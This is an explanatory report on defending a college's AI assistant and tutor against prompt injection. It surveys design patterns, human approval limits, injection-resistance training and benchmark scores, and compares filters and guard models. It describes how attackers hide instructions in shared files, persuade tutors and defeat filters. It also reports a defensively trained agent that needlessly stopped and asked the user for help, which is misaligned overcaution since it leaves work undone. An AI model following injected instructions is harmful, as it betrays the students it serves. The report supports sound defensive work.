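| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of calls before reading anything | Sending this week's timetable to an adviser | Change the content of the message |
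| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Marking a class's work | Distort the result for one document |
| Dual model | One model plans and holds the tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Finding a date in a shared file | Supply a false date |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted text | Longer jobs with several steps | Change the values the program handles |
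| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Answering a question about fees | Influence the search, but not the wording of the reply |

CaMeL uses the code pattern, and FIDES develops the dual-model one. Most of the patterns protect a user from other people's text. Context minimisation also guards against injection by the user, because the student's typed instructions are removed before the model writes its answer. It suits questions about rules and fees but not tutoring, where the reply has to address what the student wrote.

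Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worked through ten applications on paper and did not measure attack rates. One is a booking assistant whose user may try to learn a colleague's schedule. They limit the assistant to the user's own calendar permissions and keep it from reading event descriptions, where someone else could hide an instruction. The same restrictions would suit an assistant that books advising appointments.

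"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" recommends building agents for particular jobs and combining patterns, because general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models. For enrolment, the college could use an action selector that opens a form with the course already filled in. The student would then press the final button on the ordinary enrolment page. This would add one click for the student, but the agent would no longer need the enrolment tool, which is the most dangerous call in the inventory.

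### When to ask a person, and how often

The college could have a person approve tool calls that fixed rules can't judge. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that a person confirm every agent's sensitive actions where practical. They also warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that even an attentive person can miss a well-hidden one.

The number of approval requests therefore matters. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that comparisons such as 77% against 84% are unfair to monitors, because a real agent without one has to ask before every action with consequences. They counted these requests on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's o3-mini. An agent that always asked needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 19 because it asked only when a call broke a rule. With no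 approvals, the agent that always asked could complete 24% of tasks and FIDES could complete 50%. A version that told the planning model about the rules, so that it could plan around them, completed 59%.

That version could also ask the user to approve a piece of text instead of each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once and the agent does all ten. This saves nine interruptions, but it is risky with shared files, which may contain text the student has not read or cannot see. The college could more safely list the ten proposed actions on one screen, in words that the monitor's software takes directly from the tool calls. Kolluri and colleagues warn that attackers may manipulate what an approval request shows.

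None of these experiments measured how well people make approval decisions. Kolluri and colleagues counted requests and assumed users would answer them correctly. Shi and colleagues report that manual approval cut Progent's attack success rate to zero, but they assumed a security-conscious user who rejects dangerous rules. They did measure the approval workload, and found that only 6% of rule changes needed approval.

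Aljumaily and colleagues put fatigue into their simulation. They assumed that a reviewer catches a harmful call with a probability of

0.9 × (1 − 0.3*L*) × 0.93^*k*

where *L* is the average number of approval requests per ordinary task, *k* counts the attacker's earlier attempts and requests, and the middle term never falls below 0.3. With 0.57 requests per task, the reviewer catches about 75% of harmful calls at first and about 52% after five earlier ones. The formula is a guess about human behaviour, but some of the conclusions don't depend much on its exact values.

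Human approval cannot replace the monitor. In the simulation, a model under the attacker's full control and with no monitor always got a severe action approved eventually. Even when the reviewer never tired, it succeeded in 92.6% of episodes. This is because the chance of at least one mistaken approval grows with repeated requests. A reviewer with an independent 10% chance of missing each harmful request will approve at least one of ten such requests about 65% of the time.

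Capping approval requests limits this. When the software allowed one request per episode and refused the rest, the share of episodes with a severe action fell from 100% to 17.3%, still without a monitor. With a cap of two, the share was 37.4%. The cap of one reduced the completion of ordinary tasks from 99.5% to 95.4%, while the cap of two hardly affected it. The college should count requests per student per day, since a student can get round a per-conversation cap by starting a new conversation. It should also keep the ordinary enrolment page open, because an injection could otherwise use up a student's requests and lock them out.

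The simulation also suggests when to ask a reviewer about an action. Asking about only the most severe actions added nothing to the strictest monitor, which already blocked the harmful ones. Asking about milder actions, but only after the agent had read untrusted text, cut average harm from 0.69 to 0.26. This required 0.57 requests per ordinary task and lowered completion by 0.8 percentage points. If the taint tracking failed completely, harm rose only to its previous level of 0.69, because the monitor did not depend on the tracking.

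At the college, this rule would let the assistant book an appointment without asking when the conversation contains only the student's words and data from the college's own systems. After the assistant has opened a shared file, the student would have to click to confirm the same booking. The college should separate official pages from forum posts in the course search. Otherwise almost every conversation would count as tainted, and students would learn to click without reading.

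### When the student is the attacker

Researchers studying these systems make the usual assumption that the user is honest. Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages as trusted, Shi and colleagues assume a benign user, and Kolluri and colleagues exclude direct injection from their study. At the college, however, the person who approves an action may also be the attacker.

If a classmate's line in a shared file makes the agent try to drop a student's chemistry course, a confirmation box that asks "Drop chemistry?" protects the student well, because the student will want to say no. Confirmation doesn't help when the student has persuaded the agent to make a late transfer that the rules forbid, since the student is then the attacker and will approve it. The record of that approval may even make the transfer look more legitimate to the staff who find it later.

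Systems that derive permissions from the request have the same weakness. Progent's model would draft rules from the dishonest student's message, and those rules might permit the transfer. To remedy this, a college would have to use a feature that Shi and colleagues designed for general company policy, which lets an organisation add fixed rules that the software applies first and that no request can override. The college's fixed rules should draw on facts that the student cannot supply in a message, such as dates, prerequisites and recorded approvals.

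Where the college has no such fact on record, a member of staff has to decide. The assistant's actions might divide as follows.

| Action | What software can check | Who confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Switch seminar group during the change period | The request, the dates and free places | Nobody, or the student if the agent has read untrusted text |
| Drop a course during the change period | The request, the dates, and the effect on fees and funding | The student, and an adviser if funding is at risk |
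| Change enrolment after the deadline | Whether an approval is on record | The lecturer or the registrar's office |
| Send a message to a lecturer | Whether the lecturer teaches the student | The student, after reading the full text |
| See another person's record | Whether the college has recorded permission | Staff, outside the assistant |

Most requests would stay in the first two rows, so staff would see only the exceptions, many of which they probably decide already. A school with younger pupils could move more actions to staff.

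Staff approval can fail too, because a student who can persuade a model may also persuade a busy adviser, and a fluent summary from the agent could make the request more convincing. The approval screen should therefore show the proposed change and the relevant facts from the record, with the student's explanation in a separate box under the student's name. Requests for exceptions also tend to arrive together around deadlines, when staff are most likely to be tired. The published simulations don't show how many requests an adviser can judge well in an afternoon, but the college could find out by adding a few test requests that staff should refuse and counting how many they approve.

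### Permitted actions with false or harmful content

The few attacks that got past Aljumaily and colleagues' strictest monitor put false content into a report the agent was allowed to write. Their simulation left the same kind of gap, including a permitted email that carried a fraudulent link. More checking of tool-call arguments cannot close this gap, because the rules allow every argument in these calls.

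The college assistant's message tool has this gap. Suppose a student asks the assistant to read the group's file and tell the lecturer how the project is going. The monitor can check that the student asked for a message, that the lecturer teaches the course and that the agent sends only one message. It cannot detect that a classmate's hidden line in the file has made the agent write that the student did none of the work. FIDES might not stop this either. Costa and colleagues allow untrusted text in the body of a message as long as the recipient and the decision to send it are trusted, and they note that an injected email could make a summary come out empty. They could forbid untrusted content in messages altogether, but then the assistant could not summarise the file for the lecturer.

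An injection can also steer an agent's choice between permitted options. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that make an agent favour one valid product over another, because the user asked for such a purchase. A student who asks for "any seminar that fits my timetable" leaves a similar choice to the agent, and a forum post could push it towards an unpopular seminar group. The student can reduce this risk by naming the group, and the college can reduce it by having ordinary software choose from the timetable.

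The monitor does not check replies that contain no tool call. These replies can include a solution leaked by a tutor, a misleading summary, or a false request to sign in again of the kind the testers produced at Bunq. Information can also leak through the pattern of an agent's actions. The developers of CaMeL demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can see which tools an agent calls may learn something from the sequence.

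The most practical protection for messages is to show the student the exact text before the agent sends it and to tell the lecturer that an assistant drafted it. This works when the student is honest and reads the text. A dishonest student can approve a false message, but could have written the same lie in an ordinary email, and the lecturer can check both in the same way.

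## Choosing a model that resists injection

A monitor can block a forbidden tool call, but it can't detect a false statement in a permitted message or a finished solution in a tutor's reply. To prevent those, the college depends on the model's own resistance to injection, which varies widely. In PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a security vendor's benchmark of business agents, attacks succeeded in 2.4% of test cases against the most resistant model and 91.4% against the least resistant.

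### How developers train for resistance

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the operator's system prompt above the user's messages and the user's messages above text from tools. The training examples contain instructions from different levels, and the target answer follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. If the system prompt forbids doing students' coursework, a tutor trained this way should agree when a student asks for shorter replies but refuse when the student asks for finished coursework. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% on the company's test of this ranking.

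StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues published in 2024, separates the prompt from the data. Ordinary software puts reserved markers around each part and deletes any copies of those markers from the data, so an attacker can't fake the start of a new prompt. The developers then fine-tune the model on examples that include instructions planted in the data. The target answers always follow the prompt alone, so the model learns to take instructions only from the prompt.

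SecAlign, a later system from some of the same researchers, also shows the model what to avoid. Each training example pairs an answer to the user's real task with an answer that obeys the planted instruction, and preference training makes the first more likely relative to the second. In a newer version, SecAlign++, the model itself generates the preferred answers.

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, found that such training can also stop an agent from using legitimate information from its tools. In one example, a user asked an agent to change a password, and the verification code arrived through the agent's own tools. The original model used the code to finish the job. After defensive training, the model stopped and asked the user for the code, although its instructions were to finish without help. The researchers suggest that training had repeatedly penalised the model for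 obeying tool output and given it little practice in following legitimate guidance from tools. A college assistant with the same problem might read on an official page that a transfer needs a second form, but leave the student to find that form.

Their own method, RAISED, uses self-distillation, in which a model learns from a frozen copy of itself.

1. The frozen model invents small simulated jobs, each with tools, a user's request and a program that checks for success. Many of the jobs require the agent to follow guidance in a tool's output.
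2. The frozen model attempts the jobs, and the researchers keep suitable runs. They record the probabilities it gave to each possible next token.
3. In a separate role, the frozen model writes injections and chooses where to put them in the tool outputs. It doesn't see the user's request.
4. The trainable copy works through the same runs, sometimes with the injections and sometimes without. Its target is always what the frozen model predicted without them.

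In symbols, training minimises

Σᵢ *D*(*q*ᵢ ‖ *p*ᵢ)

where *q*ᵢ is the frozen model's set of probabilities for token *i* given the clean text, and *p*ᵢ is the trainable copy's set given the clean or injected text. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two sets match. A perfect score would mean that the injection made no difference to the model's output.

The table shows results for Google's Gemma-4-12B, a small open-weight model. AgentDyn is a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which outside text may contain both injections and instructions that the agent needs to follow.

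| Training | AgentDojo: attacks that worked | AgentDojo: tasks completed without attack | AgentDyn: attacks that worked | AgentDyn: tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39.5% | 84.5% | 53.4% | 61.7% |
| SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 77.3% | 1.0% | 45.6% |
| RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 1.6% | 60.0% |

Both methods stopped nearly all the attacks, but SecAlign++ lost about a quarter of the AgentDyn tasks the original model could do. But on five other tests of ordinary tool use, Gemma with SecAlign++ did about as well as before or better, and on one of them it beat RAISED by 66.0 to 61.5. The loss seems to be mainly on tasks where the agent has to act on what it reads. Dhouib and colleagues also compared the training objectives on 500 ordinary questions, using the same training data for each. Self-distillation changed the model's predictions about 30 times less than preference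 training did, and 44 to 55 times less than fine-tuning on fixed answers.

These results come from tests of three open-weight models with fixed attack texts, in which the user's request was always legitimate. RAISED probably wouldn't help against a persuasive student, because it trains the model to keep its original behaviour whenever the tool outputs are clean. An AI tutor that gave in to a sad story before the training would probably still give in afterwards. A college that runs its own open model could use a method like this, but one that rents a commercial model has to rely on the developer's training.

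Developers now also automate the search for attacks to train against. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model, trained through self-play, that finds weaknesses for the company to fix before release. It also reports that OpenAI's latest models score so close to the maximum on common robustness tests that the results are not very informative.

### What the published scores count

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, uses a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models. Gray Swan built it with developers and with government institutes in the UK and the US. Contestants hid instructions in material an agent would read, trying to make the agent leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or move money. The July version used 1,130 of the attacks that transferred best between models, across 28 scenarios.

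The score is the probability that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. Opus 5 scored 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The best model from another developer, Meta's Muse Spark, scored 16.5% for 15 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% for 15, so a single attempt against it was more likely to succeed than 15 against Opus 5.

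Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 followed in September, when the benchmark had grown to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases within 15 attempts. The rate for Opus 5 was now 4.8%, more than twice its July figure, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the version of the test. Fable 5.1's rate within 15 attempts also varied by type of work: 4.1% when the agent operated a graphical screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called tools, which is closest to the college assistant's work.

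This benchmark ranks models using attacks that people developed on other models. Anthropic explains that it leaves out the models targeted in Gray Swan's contests because they usually do worse, since contestants tailor their attacks to them. This makes the comparison fairer, but a low score doesn't measure how well a model resists attacks tailored to it.

The models rank differently in Anthropic's other tests. The table shows results with thinking on (the model reasons before it answers) and without the company's special safeguards against injection. Lower figures are better.

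| Test | What the figure counts | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, July | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% | – | 5.9% |
| Gray Swan, September | Success within 15 attempts | 4.8% | 1.0% | – |
| Coding, earlier attacker | Share of all attempts | 2.68% | 9.26% | 0.3% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Share of all attempts | 90.93% | 56.87% | 19.47% |
| Graphical screen | Share of all attempts | 0.18% | 0.07% | 2.25% |
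| Web browser | Share of all attempts | 2.09% | 2.64% | 0.28% |

Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of the three in coding and browsing but the least resistant when it operated a graphical interface. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, varied even more. VentureBeat reported that it resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, while a single attempt through a graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time. A college should therefore look for the test that most resembles its own service and give the headline figure less weight.

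The high coding figures for Fable 5.1 arise because an older model, Opus 4.8, answers in its place when a safety filter flags a request as possible hacking. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests in the test with the earlier attacker. All the successful attacks by the stronger attacker went through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. That is impressive, although the filter may have diverted the most aggressive attacks. A college should ask its supplier which model answers when a filter steps in, especially if it teaches computer security.

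In July's most quoted result, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, but this applies only to auto mode, which combines a check on incoming text with a filter that blocks dangerous tool calls. With the safeguards off, at least one of ten attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Anthropic presents auto mode as a feature of its own products, so a college that builds an assistant on the same model may not get the same protection.

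Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% against indirect injection, a figure taken from another blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. That number measures resistance, so the failure rate is 2.87%. The score can't be ranked against Gray Swan's figures unless both tests used the same attacks and the same number of attempts.

*FrontierBreach* covers newer models. PromptArmor planted attacks in realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and based them on attacks its researchers had found. The score is the share of test cases in which the attack achieved its aim, such as stealing data or installing ransomware.

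| Model | Attacks that worked | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |

The margins of error are too wide to separate GPT-6 Astra from the two Claude models, but GPT-5.6 Sol is clearly worse than every other model in the table. The leaderboard doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer version OpenAI released in November. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and advertises that its benchmark breaks leading models more often than other benchmarks do, so it has an interest in high figures. It also ran every model at medium effort, and more reasoning might change the results.

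### Scores that leave out the student

Almost all these figures come from tests in which the user is honest. Anthropic defines prompt injection as an instruction hidden in tool results, and counts an attack as successful when the model follows it as though the user had asked. That is the right test when a classmate has tampered with a shared file, but it reveals very little about what happens when the student types the attack. In that case, the agent has to follow the college's rules even though its own user is trying to get around them.

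A model that resists hidden instructions can still give in to persuasive customers. Opus 4.8 gave way to a single hidden instruction in only 0.5% of cases on Gray Swan's July benchmark, but it failed 28% of the time against the persuasive customers in *TACT-Bench*. Although the two tests count failure differently, the gap is large enough that a college shouldn't use the first figure to predict the second.

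Fable 5.1 had the best score on Gray Swan's September benchmark, yet Anthropic's broader audit of its behaviour found that the underlying model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A student could make such a claim by inventing a lecturer's approval for a late transfer. The audit also found that the model ignores explicit constraints less often than earlier models, which would help an AI tutor with a plain rule against giving answers. Neither finding appears in the prompt-injection part of the model's card, so a buyer for a school has to read the sections on general behaviour as well.

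GPT-6 Sol's score of 99.99% is more relevant because its test pits the operator's instructions against conflicting ones, but the conflict may be much more obvious than in a real tutoring session. For example, a student who says that a teacher has already revealed the answer doesn't openly contradict the system prompt. A college can ask the supplier whether the test included persuasion over several turns and whether the operator's rules were similar to the college's own.

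### Cheaper models and cheaper settings

An agent resends its whole input to the model at every step, so a service with thousands of students has a good reason to save money on the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the company's top model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and many colleges will look for something cheaper.

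Less capable versions of a model may also be less resistant to injection. On Gray Swan's July benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, 30.4% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. For the next generation, Cross gives failure rates on indirect injection equivalent to 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol and 4.20% for GPT-6 Luna. Small open models can do far worse, like the Llama grader that raised its marks for every handwritten instruction.

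Price doesn't reliably indicate how well a model resists injection. Sonnet belongs to a cheaper line than Opus, but it did better in Anthropic's coding and browser tests. In the September results, the most resistant model from a developer other than Anthropic was Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's fast, inexpensive line. Attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts in 9.2% of cases, compared with 24% to 53% for most of the other non-Anthropic models.

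Turning off a model's thinking also saves money, but it can weaken the model's resistance. When Opus 5 operated a graphical screen, 0.18% of injection attempts succeeded with thinking on and 3.57% with it off. Against the stronger coding attacker, turning thinking off raised Sonnet 5's rate from 19.47% to 40.30%, although Opus 5's fell slightly. In July, Anthropic reported a rate of 0.39% for Opus 5 on graphical screens without thinking, but Gray Swan later discovered that thinking had been on in those runs. A college should ask for scores at the settings it will use.

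The college also can't assume that an update will make a model more resistant to injection. Injections succeeded against Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 31.4% of PromptArmor's test cases and against the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro in 50.0%, a difference larger than the margins of error. If a supplier changes the model during the academic year, the college needs injection test results for the new model before students use it.

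### Whether training can be enough

After the July card came out, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* described the browser result as a possible solution but noted that the zero depended on auto mode. The model itself also improved. With thinking on and no safeguards, the share of browser attacks that worked fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5. Fable 5.1's 0.0% in tool use is stronger evidence for a service like the college assistant, because it didn't depend on safeguards made for injection. Even *FrontierBreach*, which uses attacks chosen to be difficult, shows a steep drop between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. If this continues, successful injections might become so rare that a college would worry more about ordinary mistakes.

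OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, The Decoder reports. The best evidence for this since then comes from Anthropic's September card. Gray Swan trained its automated coding attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 scenarios. The share of attempts that worked against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%, and the attacker broke every scenario at least once. Checks on incoming text reduced the rate to 18.21%, but even then every scenario was broken at least once. The model was the same in both tests, so its earlier low score had depended heavily on how good the attacker was.

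Anthropic calls this test unusually generous to the attacker, which practised on the same scenarios used for scoring and had 200 attempts at each. It argues that real attackers don't know the system they are attacking and risk detection if they keep trying. This is persuasive for a stranger who plants text on a web page, but weaker at a college, where every student can use the same assistant and test a file on it before sharing the file with a classmate. Few students could train an automated attacker, but they might not have to if someone else publishes the attacks that one finds.

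If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, zero failures would also be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The testers instead chose scenarios that contained strong attacks, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. But the attacks in the September version had been developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and a new attack aimed at the current model could succeed more often.

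A low success rate can also matter more when many people read the same text. If one forum post has a 0.1% chance of redirecting each assistant that reads it, and 1,000 students' assistants read it, the expected number of redirected assistants is one. Cross also describes how OpenAI's red team found, in simulated environments, that some injections made an agent copy them into the emails and files it produced. At the college, one successful injection of this kind could then reach other students' assistants.

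The disagreement is therefore mostly about future attackers. Optimists expect training to keep ahead of them, and this is supported by attack success rates, which have fallen from one generation of models to the next. Sceptics point out that each low score covers only the attacks available when the test was run. A contest in which skilled people attack the newest model directly, for long enough and for real money, would be better evidence than a fixed benchmark or an attacker trained on the answers. In July, Anthropic was still setting up such a bug bounty for Opus 5.

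## Adding instructions, filters and session monitoring

Besides choosing a resistant model, a college can change the text that goes into the model and check both its input and its output. These layers are quick to add, but they are also the security measures honest students are most likely to encounter, because a filter that stops attacks will also stop some ordinary questions.

| Layer | Where it acts | What it does at the college |
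|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | In the model's input | Tell the model to withhold solutions and take no orders from files |
| Spotlighting | On files and web pages, before the model reads them | Marks their text as untrusted |
| Pattern filter | On a message or file, before the model reads it | Blocks wording that matches a list |
| Guard model | In the same place | Scores the text and blocks it above a threshold |
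| Output check | On the reply, before the student sees it | Blocks a reply that has the wrong form or gives away a solution |
| Session monitor | Across a student's messages | Counts blocked attempts, slows rapid ones and looks for gradual change |

Rules and spotlighting only influence the model. The other layers can stop a message or reply regardless of how the model responds, but they also make mistakes.

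### Rules in the prompt and marked text

The simplest layer is a sentence in the system prompt telling the model not to follow instructions in documents. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, found that it had only a modest effect. They had models summarise or answer questions about 1,000 documents, each containing an injection that asked for a single keyword. The extra sentence made almost no difference with GPT-3.5-Turbo. It helped an older model more, but many attacks still worked.

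Spotlighting, their alternative, changes the untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and explains the change in the system prompt. There are three forms:

- delimiting puts a marker before and after the text
- datamarking puts a special character between all the words, so the mark runs through the whole text
- encoding converts the text into a code such as base64, which a capable model can still read.

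When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised documents, delimiting roughly halved the attack success rate. Datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. However, encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, while GPT-4 still performed well. Hines and colleagues recommend at least datamarking, and advise against delimiting because better methods are just as easy to add.

Those models are old and the attack was simple. In 2026, Dhouib and colleagues tested the delimiting form on agents with tools, and it gave no useful protection. The attack success rate on AgentDojo went from 39.5% to 43.9% for Gemma, and from 11.7% to 11.4% for NVIDIA's Nemotron. This result can't be extended to datamarking or encoding, which did much better in the original study. Dhouib and colleagues also tried repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. This lowered the attack success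 rate to 34.1% for Gemma and 6.3% for Nemotron, but it also cut Gemma's score on one test of ordinary tool use from 57 to 33. Repeating the request could make the college assistant worse at moving seminar groups without making it much safer.

Google tried a version that inserts a special token every eight characters in the sender, subject and body of an email. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it works mainly by breaking up the words of an injection, so the model is less likely to read them as a command. The protection depends on how the model splits words into tokens and may be weaker in some languages.

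A college may be able to turn on spotlighting without building anything. Microsoft's *Prompt shields content filtering* describes an encoding option in Azure that is off by default. The option adds tokens to the input, so it can raise the bill or push a long document over the size limit.

No form of spotlighting helps when the student types the attack, because the student's message is also the request the model has to act on. Spotlighting also doesn't determine which items on a classmate's checklist the agent should carry out.

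### Three filters in front of a programming tutor

Maiorano compared filters that could screen messages before they reach a programming tutor. The test set had 480 single messages in English and Brazilian Portuguese: 369 attacks from the six families described earlier, and 111 legitimate questions, such as requests for a hint or help with a bug. A language model helped generate the messages, and Maiorano reviewed them.

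The first system was Maiorano's layered filter, which has 30 patterns for suspicious wording, a step that marks off and cleans the student's code, a check on the form of the output, and a session monitor. The second was Prompt Guard 2, a small guard model from Meta. The third was NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA framework that used GPT-4.1 to judge each message in this test.

| Filter | Bypass rate | False positive rate | Average delay | Direct cost per 1,000 messages |
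|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | 69.65% | 0% | 0.03 ms | $0 |
| Layered filter | 46.34% | 0% | 2.5 ms | $0 |
| Prompt Guard | 38.48% | 3.60% | 74 ms | $0 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0% | 16.22% | 1,471 ms | $12.50 |

The costs do not include the computer that runs Prompt Guard. Maiorano argues that the layered filter offers the best balance for a tutor because it blocks no honest student and adds no noticeable delay. Maiorano calls NeMo's delays and false positives unsuitable for interactive teaching.

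The false positive rates come from only 111 legitimate messages. Prompt Guard blocked four of them and NeMo blocked 18. The layered filter blocked none, but its true rate could be as high as 2.7%, which would mean blocking hundreds of legitimate messages a week in a busy service. Maiorano had also refined its patterns to let ordinary study questions through and then tested them on questions from the same project, an advantage that outside filters did not have.

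The output check confirms that a generated exercise has the expected fields and contains no web scripts. The paper credits it with stopping some attacks, which is puzzling because the main comparison appears to have run without a tutor, so there were no real replies to check. The check also examines only the form of a reply, so a finished solution in the right field would pass. Detecting the solution takes something more like the checking agent in the maths experiments.

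### Settings that change the ranking

A guard model produces a score, and the operator sets the blocking threshold. With NeMo, the operator instead chooses stricter or looser instructions for the judging model. Maiorano's sensitivity table shows how much these choices matter.

| Filter and setting | Bypass rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Layered filter | 46.3% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard, threshold 0.031 (main comparison) | 38.5% | 3.60% |
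| Prompt Guard, threshold 0.05 | 40.7% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard, threshold 0.10 | 48.0% | 0% |
| NeMo, balanced (main comparison) | 0% | 16.22% |
| NeMo, permissive | 2.4% | 0% |

With its permissive setting, NeMo let through nine of 369 attacks and blocked no legitimate messages. Maiorano acknowledges this, but says that no threshold lets Prompt Guard match the layered filter at zero false positives while keeping the delay low. The table is consistent with that claim only if 74 milliseconds counts as a long delay, and a student waiting seconds for a reply would hardly notice it. Two competitors blocked more attacks than the layered filter without blocking any legitimate messages, so the case for the layered filter is speed and cost.

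NeMo's permissive setting takes about 1.7 seconds. A tutor could hide much of this delay by running the check while the model drafts its reply, then holding the reply until the check finishes. An agent would also have to wait for the check before making a tool call.

These comparisons overstate how well the best settings perform, because Maiorano measured them all on the test set, and picking the winner means choosing a threshold on the same messages used to score it. A threshold can do worse on messages that weren't used to choose it. For the main Prompt Guard result, Maiorano set the threshold on separate messages, aiming for a false positive rate of at most 1%, but got 3.60% on the test set. The gap between 40.7% and 46.3% is small and might not hold on a new set of messages. NeMo's lead in blocking attacks is much too large to explain this way, although its zero false positives could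 easily change. A college should choose its threshold on one sample of its students' ordinary messages and check it on another.

### What happens to messages that get through

The bypass rate counts messages that a filter lets through, whether or not they do harm. To check for harm, Maiorano sent the 171 attacks that had passed the layered filter to a tutor built on GPT-4.1 with a system prompt about teaching. The model provider's own filter rejected 71. The tutor refused or redirected the other 100 and gave no full or partial solutions.

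Maiorano warns that this depends on both the provider's filter and a good system prompt, and that the software that graded the replies could miss a subtle leak. Each attack was also a single message, whereas the maths tutors often leaked only after several turns.

The result also makes it hard to tell what the layered filter contributed. Maiorano did not send the tutor the 198 attacks that the filter blocked, so the tutor might have refused them all too. An operator can find out by running the same attacks with the filter on and off and comparing how many solutions leak.

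An attack on an agent has to get past the filter, get the model to follow it, and then produce a tool call that the monitor allows. If a filter let through 40% of attacks and the model followed 5% of those, 2% of all attacks would reach the tool monitor. The real figure could be higher, because the messages that get past a filter may also be the ones the model is most likely to follow.

A filter can also reduce harm but prevent useful work. In tests by Dhouib and colleagues, Prompt Guard 2 cut successful attacks on the Gemma agent from 39.5% to 16.1%. But the agent's completion of users' tasks fell from 64.0% to 42.9% when it was under attack, though it did not fall otherwise. A classmate who plants an injection in a shared file might therefore fail to redirect the college assistant but still stop it from summarising the file.

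### Other languages, security courses and long files

The layered filter's overall bypass rate hides a large difference between languages. The filter let through 25.1% of English attacks and 73.5% of Portuguese ones, so about 119 of the 171 messages that got through were in Portuguese. It blocked every English attack that gave the tutor a new role but none of the Portuguese ones. Maiorano found that about a third of the Portuguese attack patterns had no matching rule. Disguised text was the only type of attack that the filter blocked more often in Portuguese.

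Guard models can also perform worse in some languages than in others. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports scores on a general test of harmful prompts, where 100 is perfect. WildGuard scored 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic, while a version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard scored 92.1 and 88.4. The test was not about prompt injection, but the results suggest that a large gap is avoidable. A college with international students should test a guard in the languages they use and account for students switching languages mid-conversation.

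Filters also affect honest students unequally. For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) collected 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security, system prompts and AI behaviour. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 15.2% of them, although it caught only 36.9% of the attacks in the main test. A simple list of keywords and patterns caught only 3.5% of the attacks and flagged 22.9% of the harmless prompts, apparently because security vocabulary alone can trigger it.

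One detector that the researchers trained scored above 0.98 out of 1 on the main test, on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, but it still flagged 31% of the harmless prompts from public collections. Raising the threshold for flagging a prompt did not solve this, because its false alarms often had high confidence scores. Extra training on harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on similar prompts, but many remained on the prompts from public collections.

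Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so the rates don't predict how often a filter would block ordinary students. The rates are a better guide to what computer security students would experience. Law students may also have trouble, since two of the detectors flagged about a quarter of harmless legal texts. For one of those detectors, the figure varied widely between training runs.

Guards can also perform poorly on long files. In *LongPIBench* (2026), Prompt Guard 2 missed none of the injections in three tasks with long inputs, but it flagged 41% of the harmless inputs in CV screening, 75% in paper review and 95% in email summaries. The original Prompt Guard flagged at most 4% of the harmless inputs but missed between 42% and 98% of the injections. A guard that works acceptably on chat messages could therefore reject most essays. An operator has to test messages and uploads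 separately, and may need a different guard for each. Microsoft's service already has one shield for what the user types and another for documents.

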